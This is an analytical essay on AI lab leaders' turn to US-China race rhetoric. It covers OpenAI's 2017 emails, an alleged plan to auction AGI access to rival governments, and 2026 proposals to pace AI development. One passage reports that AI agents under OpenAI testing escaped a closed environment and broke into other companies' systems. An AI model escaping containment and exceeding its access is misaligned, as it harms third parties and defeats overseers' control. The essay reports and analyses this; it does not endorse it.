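OpenAI (2024) says its leaders realized in early 2017 that building AGI would take billions of dollars' worth of compute. Sutskever explained why in an update to Musk that June. Large computer clusters had previously let labs run many experiments at once, but this gave them little advantage, so a university could still compete with Google. Researchers had now learned to combine hundreds of chips to run an experiment a hundred times bigger in the same time. The smallest competitive cluster had therefore grown 10- to 100-fold.

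OpenAI was a long way behind in July 2017, nine months before its charter warned about a race. It had 55 people and 600 GPUs, the chips used for training, while Sutskever, its chief scientist, estimated that Google Brain, another of Google's AI labs, had about 100,000 GPUs. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible and thought the hardware for AGI might eventually cost less than \$10 billion. He also wanted OpenAI to have the best AI results every year and to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", possibly through exclusive access to a startup's new chips.

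On 31 January 2018, Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman replied the same day with a plan for custom chips, a massive data center and a staff of 900 by the end of 2020. He also wrote in that email that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI needed to communicate a "better red than dead" outlook, a Cold War slogan for preferring communist rule to nuclear war. Brockman meant that OpenAI would not destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race" to build AGI.

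That is very close to the charter's promise to stop competing, and Brockman made the point privately about two months before Altman sent Musk a draft of the charter. This is good evidence that the pledge reflected a real concern. But Brockman listed the point under the heading "Moral high ground", which he called "our biggest tool", so he also saw its value to OpenAI's reputation. His plan, much like the later charter, was for OpenAI to try hard to win and refuse only to finish the race recklessly.

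### China in 2017

The earliest email about China in the archive dates from 21 July 2017. Musk forwarded a New York Times article about Beijing's new plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and told Brockman and Sutskever, "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop." He added that this was "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman replied "100% agreed" and listed three stages for OpenAI: a nonprofit until the end of 2017, then a for-profit company making AI and hardware, and finally a "government project", whose date he left open. In the version OpenAI released, a blacked-out passage follows the list.

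Musk was worried about theft, not about China overtaking OpenAI. He called it *another* reason because they already had others. Eight days earlier, Brockman had reported after a meeting that Musk thought the nonprofit structure might no longer be right, and said that he and Sutskever agreed. Musk thus cited China as extra support for a change they were already considering, as OpenAI did in much of its 2025 lobbying.

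Altman reportedly went much further with the US government. In April 2026, the New Yorker published "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?" by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to Landymore, in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*, they found that from 2017 on, Altman repeatedly warned American intelligence officials that a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" was already under way. He said OpenAI could keep pace with it only if the government provided billions of dollars. When officials asked how he knew, he said, "I've heard things."

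In *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, Kanchwala (2026) adds that Altman promised proof and never delivered it. An official who looked into the claim found no evidence that the project existed and told the New Yorker, "It was just being used as a sales pitch."

Landymore goes too far in writing that the official concluded Altman had "made it all up". The official's failure to find a project makes the claim doubtful, but it can't show whether Altman invented it, repeated a rumor or exaggerated something real. Beijing did have an ambitious AI plan, which newspapers had covered. But that plan aimed to lead in AI by 2030 and covered farming and manufacturing as well as security, which is very different from a crash program to build AGI. Altman would have had good reason to worry about the public plan even if he had no evidence of such a program.

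Kanchwala also reports that Altman often compared AGI to the Manhattan Project but drew different lessons from it for different audiences. He stressed national competition to officials, and the dangers of AGI and the need for international coordination to people concerned about safety. If so, he had been adjusting his message in this way for at least six years when he made differing remarks in Washington and Beijing in 2023.

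### The "countries plan"

OpenAI's leaders also considered getting money from several governments at once. According to the New Yorker, the idea grew out of an attempt to prevent a race. Page Hedley, OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, gave executives a presentation in 2017 on avoiding a "catastrophic" arms race. He suggested a coalition of AI labs that would eventually work with an international body like NATO. Hedley recalls that Brockman kept asking how this would help OpenAI raise money and win. Brockman then proposed playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps in a bidding war.

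Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described the aim as "a prisoner’s dilemma, where all of the nations need to give us funding". He said this "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous", according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders*.

A prisoner's dilemma is a situation in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose OpenAI offers early access to AGI to two rival countries for a price of 30. A country that gets access alone gains an advantage worth 50, and its rival loses 50. If both get access, the advantages cancel out. After paying the price, the results are:

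| | B pays | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays** | A −30, B −30 | A 20, B −50 |
| **A refuses** | A −50, B 20 | A 0, B 0 |

If B refuses, A gets 20 by paying and nothing by refusing. If B pays, A loses 30 by paying and 50 by refusing. A should therefore pay either way, and so should B. Each ends up 30 worse off than if both had refused, and OpenAI collects 60.

In the earlier example, two labs deciding whether to skip a safety test would both run it if they trusted each other enough. Trust wouldn't end the bidding war, because a country does better by paying even if it is sure its rival will refuse. The countries could escape only through an enforceable agreement. Hedley wanted to bring governments together, but the bidding war could work only if they stayed apart.

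The plan also required governments to believe that OpenAI was likely to build AGI, which was a hard case to make in 2017. Sutskever estimated that OpenAI had less than 1 percent as many GPUs as Google Brain. A government worried about AGI could have funded another lab instead, and the US government could have tried to stop OpenAI from dealing with the Russian or Chinese government.

Some staff were appalled. Hedley told the New Yorker that nobody disputed they might be discussing the most destructive technology ever invented, and summed up the proposal as "what if we sold it to Putin?" A junior researcher remembered thinking at a company meeting that the proposal was "completely fucking insane". Executives still discussed it with at least one potential donor, and dropped it only after several employees talked about quitting. Hedley believes Altman always gave more weight to the prospect of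 losing staff than to the risk of war between great powers.

### A second account and OpenAI's denials

In September 2026 the journalist Kevin Roose published another account in The Atlantic, drawing on internal emails and more than 150 interviews for a book about AGI. According to 龙's report for a Chinese financial news site, *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, five people described the plan to Roose and attributed it to Sutskever as well as Brockman. The two men reasoned that governments would eventually take something as important as AGI away from a private company, so OpenAI might as well sell the rights early and use the money to build it. That fits Brockman's July 2017 email, in which the last stage was a government project, though the email doesn't mention an auction.

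According to *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, Roose's sources said the plan began as an international consortium in which countries would develop AGI together, share the benefits and manage the risks. They said it then became a scheme in which the United States, China and Russia would pay to compete for priority access. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Reportedly Considered Deals With China and Russia and Courted Kanye West* (2026) also describes the Atlantic's story as one about access.

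Amodei objected to the plan in a December 2017 email to Brockman, Sutskever and other executives, warning that it would intensify an arms race, might lead to human rights abuses and would damage OpenAI's moral legitimacy.

OpenAI disputes both accounts. It called The New Yorker's description "ridiculous" and said that at most "ideas were batted around at a high level" about encouraging cooperation between nations. It told The Atlantic that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country.

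OpenAI accepts that its leaders discussed some arrangement involving several countries, and Roose's sources agree that the first version was cooperative. The remaining disagreement is over whether it became a bidding war and how seriously executives took it. A denial that OpenAI considered selling AGI itself doesn't clearly rule out that it considered selling early access.

Amodei's email is the best evidence against OpenAI's version because he wrote it at the time, long before he had a competing company to promote. People don't usually warn colleagues about human rights abuses in response to a vague idea about cooperation. He might have misunderstood the proposal or described it uncharitably, but he evidently thought it was still under consideration that December. The New Yorker also says it reviewed documents from the time.

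The witnesses are not fully independent. Clark and Amodei both left to found Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, and some of the people who spoke to Roose may also have spoken to Farrow and Marantz. Hedley was defending his own proposal against Brockman's. Tech Newsday's *Former OpenAI employee alleges plan for AGI bidding war* (2024) reported an earlier version of the story that June, from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher. His account is hearsay, since he had heard about the plan "from multiple people". Al-Sibai's *Former OpenAI Employee Says Company Had Plan to Start AGI Bidding War* explains that he was also in a dispute with OpenAI over why it had fired him. But his interview shows that the allegation was circulating nearly two years before the New Yorker article.

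The two main accounts give different reasons for the plan's end. The New Yorker reports that staff threatened to quit, while Roose reports that OpenAI shelved the idea when Microsoft became involved. Both could be true if the staff's anger stopped the plan and Microsoft's money later removed the need for it.

Fortune (2026) reports that the judge in Musk's lawsuit quoted Brockman's private notes from September 2017, in which he asked, "Financially, what will take me to \$1B?" He was writing about the negotiations with Musk, not about China or Russia. The notes make Hedley's portrayal of Brockman as preoccupied with money more believable, but they don't show whether he would have sold AGI to a foreign government.

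The evidence for Altman's remarks to intelligence officials is thinner. The official who dismissed them as a sales pitch is unnamed, and no released email records what Altman said. Musk did not send Altman his July 2017 message about China.

### What the private record does to the dates

Even without the New Yorker's reporting, the emails show that two of OpenAI's leaders had discussed China as a threat with Musk nine months before the charter. The charter doesn't mention China, but people at OpenAI had already thought about it.

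If the New Yorker's account is right, Altman cited China when he asked for government money in 2017, about seven years before he made the argument prominently in public in his July 2024 op-ed. He asked for enough money to keep pace with China, so on a strict reading his claim, like Zuckerberg's 2018 testimony, doesn't meet the test for race rhetoric. It is still a race argument, and a more alarming one than Zuckerberg's.

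Altman's early use of the argument doesn't show that he believed it at the time. If the official was right about the sales pitch, Altman had learned by 2017 that fear of China might bring in money. If he did believe in a secret Chinese project, his 2023 appeal to researchers in Beijing is harder to explain, unless he had changed his mind by then or thought cooperation was worth trying anyway.

Musk's public rhetoric moved in the opposite direction for a time. In 2017 he privately expected China to do whatever it took to get OpenAI's technology, but in 2023 he told a hostile congressman that China was on "Team Humanity".

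Amodei's December 2017 email partly supports his later claim that he had long wanted America to stay ahead. It shows that he already feared what some governments might do with AGI, which gave him a reason to keep it from authoritarian states years before he publicly argued that democracies should get there first. But his first objection was that the plan would make an arms race worse, and he doesn't call for an American lead in the parts of the email that have been reported.

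## Which events came before the change

An event can have started a leader's turn to race rhetoric only if it happened before the first statement in which that leader named China or authoritarian states as the rival and a lead over them as the goal. An earlier event is not necessarily the cause, because a company may plan an op-ed, a new hire and a data center in the same months for the same reason.

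The dates to compare are 23 July 2024 for Zuckerberg, 25 July 2024 for Altman and October 2024 for Amodei. Amodei had already told the Senate in July 2023 that America had to maintain its lead, and he missed the test only because he did not name the "adversaries". The following month, he said in his interview with Patel that the Chinese were "trying very aggressively to catch up", but he didn't call for a lead there. He had therefore called for a lead and named China in public, but in separate statements about two weeks apart.

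| Date | Event | Before Amodei's testimony (July 2023)? | Before Altman's op-ed (July 2024)? | Before Amodei's essay (October 2024)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | US chip export controls | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 17 November 2023 | OpenAI's board fires Altman, who returns within days | No | Yes | Yes |
| Early 2024 | Chris Lehane joins OpenAI | No | Yes | Yes |
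| 10 January 2024 | OpenAI drops its ban on military use | No | Yes | Yes |
| February to September 2024 | Fight over California's SB 1047 | No | Partly | Yes |
| 4 June 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner publishes "Situational Awareness" | No | Yes | Yes |
| 13 June 2024 | Paul Nakasone joins OpenAI's board | No | Yes | Yes |
| By August 2024 | Lehane takes over OpenAI's global policy | No | Unclear | Yes |
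| 5 November 2024 | Trump wins the US election | No | No | No |
| 19 November 2024 | A congressional commission calls for an AGI "Manhattan Project" | No | No | No |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump takes office; DeepSeek releases R1 | No | No | No |
| 21 January 2025 | OpenAI and its partners announce Stargate | No | No | No |

The answers for Zuckerberg are the same as for Altman. The date of the chip controls comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the press release that announced them. OpenAI did not announce its change in military policy, and the public learned of it two days later from The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). OpenAI (2024) announced the appointment of Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National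 Security Agency.

DeepSeek R1, Stargate, Trump's second term and the commission's report all came too late to have started any of the three turns. Any influence between the commission and the labs may have run from the labs to Washington, since people in San Francisco were talking about a government AGI project months earlier.

Six of the events began in the eight months or so before Altman's op-ed. If he had published it at almost any other time in 2024, one of the listed events would still have come shortly before it, so a short gap is weak evidence of a link. In May 2024, he told a Brookings webinar that OpenAI still had no settled answer on how to balance America's side against everyone's benefit. Earlier events could still have changed his mind, but only slowly. Only Aschenbrenner's essay and Nakasone's appointment clearly fall between the webinar and the op-ed.

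### Aschenbrenner's essay

According to Fortune (2025), Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had fired, was known in AI safety circles but not to most people until he put a 165-page essay online in June 2024.

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) measures AI progress in orders of magnitude, or tenfold increases. He estimates that training compute and algorithms each improve by about half an order of magnitude a year. Together they give a tenfold gain every year, or 10,000-fold in four years. He adds a gain from turning chatbots into agents that can work by themselves. In his view, AI went from roughly the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and another jump of that size by 2027 makes AGI by then "strikingly plausible".

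He then expects hundreds of millions of AGIs to take over AI research and make ten years of algorithmic progress in one year or less. At his rate, that is a 100,000-fold improvement. This step makes a small lead over China seem so important. If research runs ten times faster, a country that is six months behind lacks what used to be five years of progress.

Aschenbrenner concludes that superintelligence would bring "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the survival of the free world is at stake. He accuses the labs of handing their secrets to the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) through poor security, and predicts that the US government will have its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He writes that "if we're lucky, we'll be in an all-out race with the CCP", and that otherwise there will be a war.

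Sam Altman's op-ed came seven weeks after Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay "Situational Awareness" and has a lot in common with it. Both men wanted better protection for model weights and many more power plants, and both thought the democratic world had to win the AI race. But Altman's four requests did not include a government AGI project, and there is no evidence that he took the argument from Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had recently fired.

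They could easily have been drawing on the same conversations. Aschenbrenner presents much of the essay as a report of what people in San Francisco were already saying, and lists "SF-gossip" among its sources. He thanks Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had both left OpenAI the month before. But Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) calls his view of AGI a minority one in the industry, so the gossip may have come from a fairly small group. Axios also notes that he was an AI investor. The hedge fund he started soon afterwards now manages more than \$1.5 billion, according to Transformer.

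In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) disputes the assumptions behind the essay's 2027 forecast. The essay could be wrong and still have been influential, so this objection does not affect whether it caused the change. The dates do affect that question, because the essay came almost a year after Amodei's testimony, and GZERO Media thought that Altman's argument was "not new" by July 2024 and that only his policy requests had become more detailed. According to Transformer, Amodei also credited a different source for the entente strategy in "Machines of Loving Grace", a draft from RAND, which is a research organization with close ties to the US government.

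### New information about Chinese AI

The leaders may have changed their rhetoric simply because they learned that China was catching up. If so, the change should follow a visible Chinese advance, and the leaders should mention that advance. All the labs should also react at about the same time, because they can all test the same Chinese models.

Three of the leaders turned to race rhetoric within about three months of one another, which fits this explanation, but the other evidence does not. Altman's evidence in the op-ed was Putin's remark and China's AI plan, both from 2017. Outside estimates of the gap did not change dramatically either. The Wall Street Journal's estimate in June 2023 and Werner's in August 2024 differed by about a year at most, and they used different methods, so they may not show any narrowing. DeepSeek R1 is the sort of event that would support this explanation, but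 it came six months after the op-ed.

Amodei fits even less well, because he started arguing for keeping the US lead when he thought it was large. In 2023 he told Patel that the United States was "substantially ahead". He worried about what would happen later if China came to see AI as a source of national power. He expected it would then do whatever worked best, which could lead it to AGI. Some people expected the Communist Party's desire for stability to keep China away from AGI, and he thought this might hold for a while, at least for consumer products.

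He thought one event, the release of ChatGPT, had changed China's behavior. He called it a "starting gun" for Chinese developers, so he had learned something about China's effort, though not necessarily about its progress. ChatGPT came out early enough to have influenced his testimony. But it explains Altman's change poorly, because Altman knew about ChatGPT's effect better than almost anyone and still asked researchers in Beijing for help six months after its release.

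Another version of the explanation concerns theft. In March 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen compared the security of American labs to Swiss cheese and wrote that OpenAI "must be immediately nationalized". Hetzner (2024), in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’*, explains that Andreessen was mocking OpenAI's supporters for favoring secrecy and did not really want nationalization. Musk, who was suing OpenAI, agreed that a state could easily steal its technology. Four months later Altman put security first among his requests.

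This criticism may have influenced that part of the op-ed, but it was about weaknesses at American labs, and neither man reported any new Chinese achievement. The fear wasn't new either, since Musk had warned OpenAI's leaders in 2017 that China would do whatever it took to get their technology.

### Money, power and chips

A second possibility is that the labs started talking about China when they needed more than private investors could give them. If so, the rhetoric should grow with their building plans and appear next to requests for infrastructure. OpenAI's rhetoric should change most, because it had huge plans and no profitable parent company. Google and Meta, which can fund data centers from advertising income, should have less reason to change theirs.

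The timing fits Altman's change in rhetoric. According to Aschenbrenner, in the year before June 2024 the talk in San Francisco went from \$10 billion compute clusters to \$100 billion clusters and then to trillion-dollar ones, while companies scrambled for power contracts and electrical transformers. Altman asked for data centers and power plants in his op-ed, and he told Axios (2024) that the next president would have to make "some very substantial decisions" about AI.

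Lehane made the connection explicit that October in an interview with Albergotti (2024), *Sam Altman's political 'guru' on the US election and democratic AI*. He said everything came down to whether "democratic AI is going to prevail over autocratic AI". He then estimated that the country would need 50 gigawatts for AI by 2030, which no company could supply alone. He wanted special economic zones that could bring power online faster and a national transmission line policy, which he compared to President Eisenhower's highway program.

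OpenAI had needed billions before, and in 2019 it got money from Microsoft without any public talk of beating authoritarian governments. But a company that needs permits and grid connections has to persuade government officials, because an investor like Microsoft cannot approve an interstate transmission line. National competition is a good argument to use on those officials. Altman's reported remarks to intelligence officials in 2017 fit this pattern because he was asking the government for money then too.

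The explanation is much weaker for the other leaders. Amodei began arguing for an American lead in 2023, long before Anthropic asked the government for new electric power in March 2025. Zuckerberg used his July 2024 essay to defend open models, not to ask for electricity. Hassabis, who had Google's money behind him, made the mildest case for a lead, which fits the explanation. But he also differed from Altman in his views about races, so money alone can't explain his restraint.

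Nor does the timing show which came first in Altman's mind. Someone who sincerely feared Chinese AI would also want more American data centers.

### A different audience in Washington

The last explanation is that the leaders adapted to what people in power wanted to hear. If so, their language should change after the government changes, fastest at the companies with the most at stake in Washington and first in statements to officials.

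The 2024 election came too late to have started the change. Altman published his op-ed four days after President Biden ended his re-election campaign, when nobody knew who would win. Altman told Axios that AI mattered far more to the country as a whole than to either party. He may have been preparing for either result, and a message about beating authoritarian governments was safe because both parties liked it.

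Washington's interest in China also long predated the op-ed. Transformer traces it through the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. In 2021 the commission warned about China's progress and asked for tighter controls on chip-making equipment, and the October 2022 controls followed. Tarun Chhabra, who later became Anthropic's head of national security, helped create them. Amodei was therefore defending an existing policy when he told senators in 2023 to secure the chip supply, and the controls may well have shaped how he argued for it.

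OpenAI changed how it dealt with Washington between 2023 and 2024. Anna Makanju, a former Obama administration official, had led its policy team and sat behind Altman when he asked the Senate to require licenses. In *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, Lapowsky calls Altman's brief removal in November 2023 a turning point for the company's leadership and strategy. Lehane, a Democratic strategist who had fought regulation for Airbnb and the cryptocurrency industry, advised Altman during the crisis. He joined OpenAI in early 2024 and had replaced Makanju by August.

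OpenAI also increased its lobbying spending, from \$260,000 in 2023 to \$1.75 million in 2024, Fortune (2025) reported. Across all clients, lobbying firms have earned nearly \$300 million from AI work since the start of 2023, according to Bloomberg Government.

The change in military policy and Nakasone's appointment came in the same period. Together these events are reasonable evidence that OpenAI reorganized itself to deal with the government and that the op-ed was part of this. They are less convincing as separate causes, because Altman had regained control of the company by then and may have wanted the new strategy first, then hired the people to carry it out.

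The fight over SB 1047 could also have contributed. Opponents of the bill were already warning that it would help China, and OpenAI told Lapowsky that it had opposed the bill before Lehane officially took over policy. If that is right, the company was turning against state regulation around the time of the op-ed. In early September, a group of employees signed an open letter supporting the bill, after Jason Kwon, the chief of strategy, told staff they could.

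These events don't explain Amodei's statements, since his company did not have a board crisis or bring in Lehane. Zuckerberg had already warned the Senate about Chinese competitors in 2018. A change of audience is therefore a good explanation for part of Altman's shift, but not for the shift across the industry.

### Did R1 and Trump's return make the rhetoric stronger?

Most of the language was already in use before the election. Six days before the vote, Lehane told Albergotti that countries in parts of Africa and the Middle East were like swing states and would have to choose between the United States and China. Fortune (2024) reported that after Trump won, Altman congratulated him and wrote that it was "critically important that the U.S. maintains its lead", repeating an argument he had made in July.

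OpenAI's language then became blunter. By March 2025 it was telling the White House that American AI had to prevail over "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI". Lehane had made the same contrast the previous October without naming the Chinese Communist Party. Axios (2025) observed in March that the top AI companies had moved from "begging for regulation" to talking confidently about growing and beating China.

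DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump took office, so the dates can't separate the two influences. The content of the companies' requests is more useful. OpenAI cited R1 to claim that America's lead was narrowing. Trump's return is a better explanation for the harder line on regulation, because he revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day. David Sacks later said that R1 proved Trump right to revoke it, but Trump could hardly have been responding to a model released that same day, so Sacks was using R1 to justify a decision Trump had already made.

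The companies also reacted differently to R1 and the new president. Google barely mentioned China in its March 2025 submission. Anthropic asked for stricter chip controls, which Semafor noted put it at odds with Microsoft and Nvidia, and which also put it at odds with Sacks. Amodei told Schneider that he had long held his views on keeping America ahead, and R1 mainly led him to restate them with a deadline. If either event had forced companies to talk more about China, Google would probably have done so too.

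OpenAI depended more on the president's goodwill than they did. Altman had announced Stargate at the White House on 21 January and had given \$1 million to the inauguration fund. Brockman gave \$25 million that year to a pro-Trump super PAC, in a personal capacity according to OpenAI. It seems likely that the new administration strengthened OpenAI's rhetoric and that R1 gave the company a new example. OpenAI had begun fighting state rules before the election, but Altman openly rejected requiring federal approval for new models in May 2025, after Trump had taken office and R1 had been released.

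### Records that could settle the question

The table leaves out that people also act on what they expect. Stargate was announced too late to have prompted the op-ed, but OpenAI must have been planning large data centers well before then. Altman could also have been thinking about a second Trump term in July 2024. Public dates show when outsiders learned of something, which may be months after it began to influence a company.

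Drafts of the op-ed would be the most useful evidence about Altman. If the first version was a request for power plants and someone added the authoritarian threat later, the need for infrastructure probably came first. If he was writing about authoritarian AI before Lehane arrived, the new policy team did not introduce that theme. OpenAI's board minutes from the months after Altman's return could show whether the directors discussed military customers, Nakasone and the company's message as one plan.

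Letters and emails between the labs and officials would be the best test of the audience explanation. Public lobbying reports list spending and subjects but not what was said, so they can't show whether a White House aide advised a company to bring up China or the company thought of it. Messages from before October 2022 in which Amodei argued for chip controls would show that he held this view before the policy. The absence of such messages would make it more likely that he adopted an argument Washington had already accepted.

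Musk's lawsuit has made public records of this kind from 2015 to 2018. Almost no comparable records are public from 2023 and 2024, when Altman went from asking Beijing for help to warning about authoritarian AI.

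## Proposals to slow down, and their conditions on China

The first prominent proposal to slow AI development did not mention China. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signers objected to an "out-of-control race" between developers. They wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that included "all key actors," but did not say whether China was one. If the labs refused, governments were to step in.

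Musk signed the 2023 pause letter, but Altman and Amodei did not. Altman gave his objections that spring, while Amodei explained his view most fully three years later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026). Amodei says that slowing down "made little sense back then" because nobody had a good use for the extra time. He argues that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

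The letter's signers wanted labs and outside experts to use the six months to write shared safety rules. Amodei was also less opposed to a slowdown in 2023 than this suggests. He told the Senate that July that compulsory safety tests might slow AI substantially, and he accepted that. But he saw the slowdown as a side effect of testing, whereas the signers wanted the delay itself.

### From January to early September 2026

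In January 2026, Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that a slowdown could not work. If every company in the democracies slowed down, he wrote, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", and he did not see how anyone could persuade them to stop. In May OpenAI suggested a form of global AI governance that could include China.

In June, a week after Anthropic published a statement about a possible pause, an interviewer asked Amodei about it. He said "we should be willing to at least try", according to 6abc's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI*. But he said all the relevant players, "including geopolitical adversaries", would have to agree, and others would have to be able to check that they complied. Under these conditions, China could prevent an American pause by refusing to join, and Amodei did not think it would act responsibly.

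An accident in July made the question more urgent. OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from a closed environment and broken into other companies' systems. Altman said he felt this security breach more "viscerally" than any earlier one, and OpenAI paused some of its own training. "We may have to pace the rate of AI development," he told a podcast soon afterwards, so that society had time to prepare for each new level of capability. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports both remarks, and in the remarks it quotes, Altman did not make China's agreement a condition of slowing down.

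A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading labs published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signers included senior executives. The signers asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever became necessary. They could agree on this while disagreeing about when to use the tools, and they did not have to decide how much of America's lead to give up or what to do if China refused to slow down.

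In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi counted 1,224 signatures on the statement and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it. OpenAI wrote that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", and that it hoped to help with work led by the US government, alongside other labs and the open-source community.

Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, soon went further. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes him as saying that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". Pachocki hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards existed across the labs. He also wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority, but in the passage Sloan quotes, he does not make the voluntary slowdowns conditional on it.

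### Amodei's three steps and his limit

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind in September. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. He thought AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. The second was the accident at OpenAI. It did little damage, but he feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents, equally out of line with its developers' wishes, could do catastrophic harm. He added that less serious incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

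Both reasons reflect Amodei's increased worry about American AI, and neither involves China. He had not decided that China was less of a threat or found a way to verify an agreement with it.

He proposed three steps, which the world would not have to take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever other companies did.
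2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei wrote that parts of this would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible".

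The first two steps don't involve China. This is the main change from June, when he said a pause needed everyone's consent. Pacing, as he defines it, doesn't stop training or technical progress, so the democracies could begin by themselves.

*Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that any slowdown in the democracies must be "limited by the lead" that American companies hold over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. If American labs slowed by more than that, he argued, Chinese projects that had not slowed would overtake them and run the same risks the Americans had been trying to avoid. If those projects got through safely, China could dominate the democracies militarily.

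He therefore also wanted to lengthen the lead. He asked Washington to deny China advanced chips and chip-making equipment, and to act against smuggling and the use of data centers abroad. He also called for action against distillation and for better security at the labs. He wrote that together these measures could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

### How much slowing a lead allows

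Simple arithmetic shows what the limit permits. Suppose the rival, at its current speed, would need *L* months to reach the leader's present position, and the leader slows to a fraction *r* of the rival's speed. Each month the rival makes one month's progress and the leader makes *r* months' progress, so the gap shrinks by 1 − *r* months and closes after *L*/(1 − *r*) months.

A six-month lead at half speed therefore lasts 6/(1 − 0.5), or 12 months. Other cases look like this:

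| Lead at the start | Leader stops completely | Leader at half the rival's speed | Leader at three-quarters of the rival's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 24 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |

Slowing down instead of stopping makes the lead last longer but doesn't increase the total delay. A leader six months ahead could stop completely and gain six months for safety work before its rival drew level. At half speed, it would take the rival 12 months to draw level, but the leader would make six months' progress in that time, so it would gain the same six months. If both sides can run at the same full speed, the total delay available is always *L*.

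The size of the American lead is a problem for Amodei's own plan. He writes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. America would need a lead of about that length to gain the time without China's help, but Anthropic put the lead at "at least several months" in May, and Graylin put it at two to three months. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, but until then most of the extra time would have to come from China slowing down too.

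The calculation assumes that the rival's speed doesn't depend on the leader's, but a rival that copies the leader would also slow down. Suppose half of China's progress comes from its own research and half from imitating American models. If American labs drop to half speed, the copied half of China's progress eventually drops by half, and China advances at three-quarters of its old speed. The gap then closes by a quarter of a month each month, so a six-month lead lasts 24 months instead of 12. A rival that only copied would never overtake the leader. The rival's slowdown would take time to appear, because a rival that is behind still has plenty to copy.

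Amodei and other supporters of chip controls say that Chinese labs rely heavily on distillation. If they are right, slowing down would shrink America's lead less than his limit implies. If Chinese labs mostly make their own advances, the limit is more realistic, but cracking down on distillation would do less to widen the lead.

### Whether America would lose the race by slowing down

Trump rejected the idea the day after the essay appeared, saying that America was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Leavy (2026) agreed in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Amodei's plan would give up part of a valuable lead, but he wanted the slowdown to end before China caught up, so the objection fits the 2023 letter better than his essay. Critics who call the plan a gift have to show that America could not measure its lead accurately, or that its labs could not speed up again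 in time.

The lead over China is hard to measure. If officials believe it is nine months when it is three, a planned year at half speed would let China move ahead after six months. Estimates of the lead in 2026 differed by several months, and a cautious government that used the lowest would allow hardly any slowing.

The most detailed analysis of whether slowing down would harm US national security is *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), written for the research organization Forethought. Parrack assumes that slowing down is a good idea for safety and concludes that the US can do it without unacceptable harm to its security. The reason given is that having about nine times as much AI compute as China matters more than the US research lead of a few months.

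By Parrack's figures, a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one. The extra compute might make its research only about 1.9 times as fast, because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. The leader's full speed in the calculation above then becomes 1.9 instead of 1. At half speed, the American lab would still move at 0.95 times its rival's speed, and a six-month lead would last 6/0.05, or 120 months. Above about 53 percent of its full speed, it would not lose ground.

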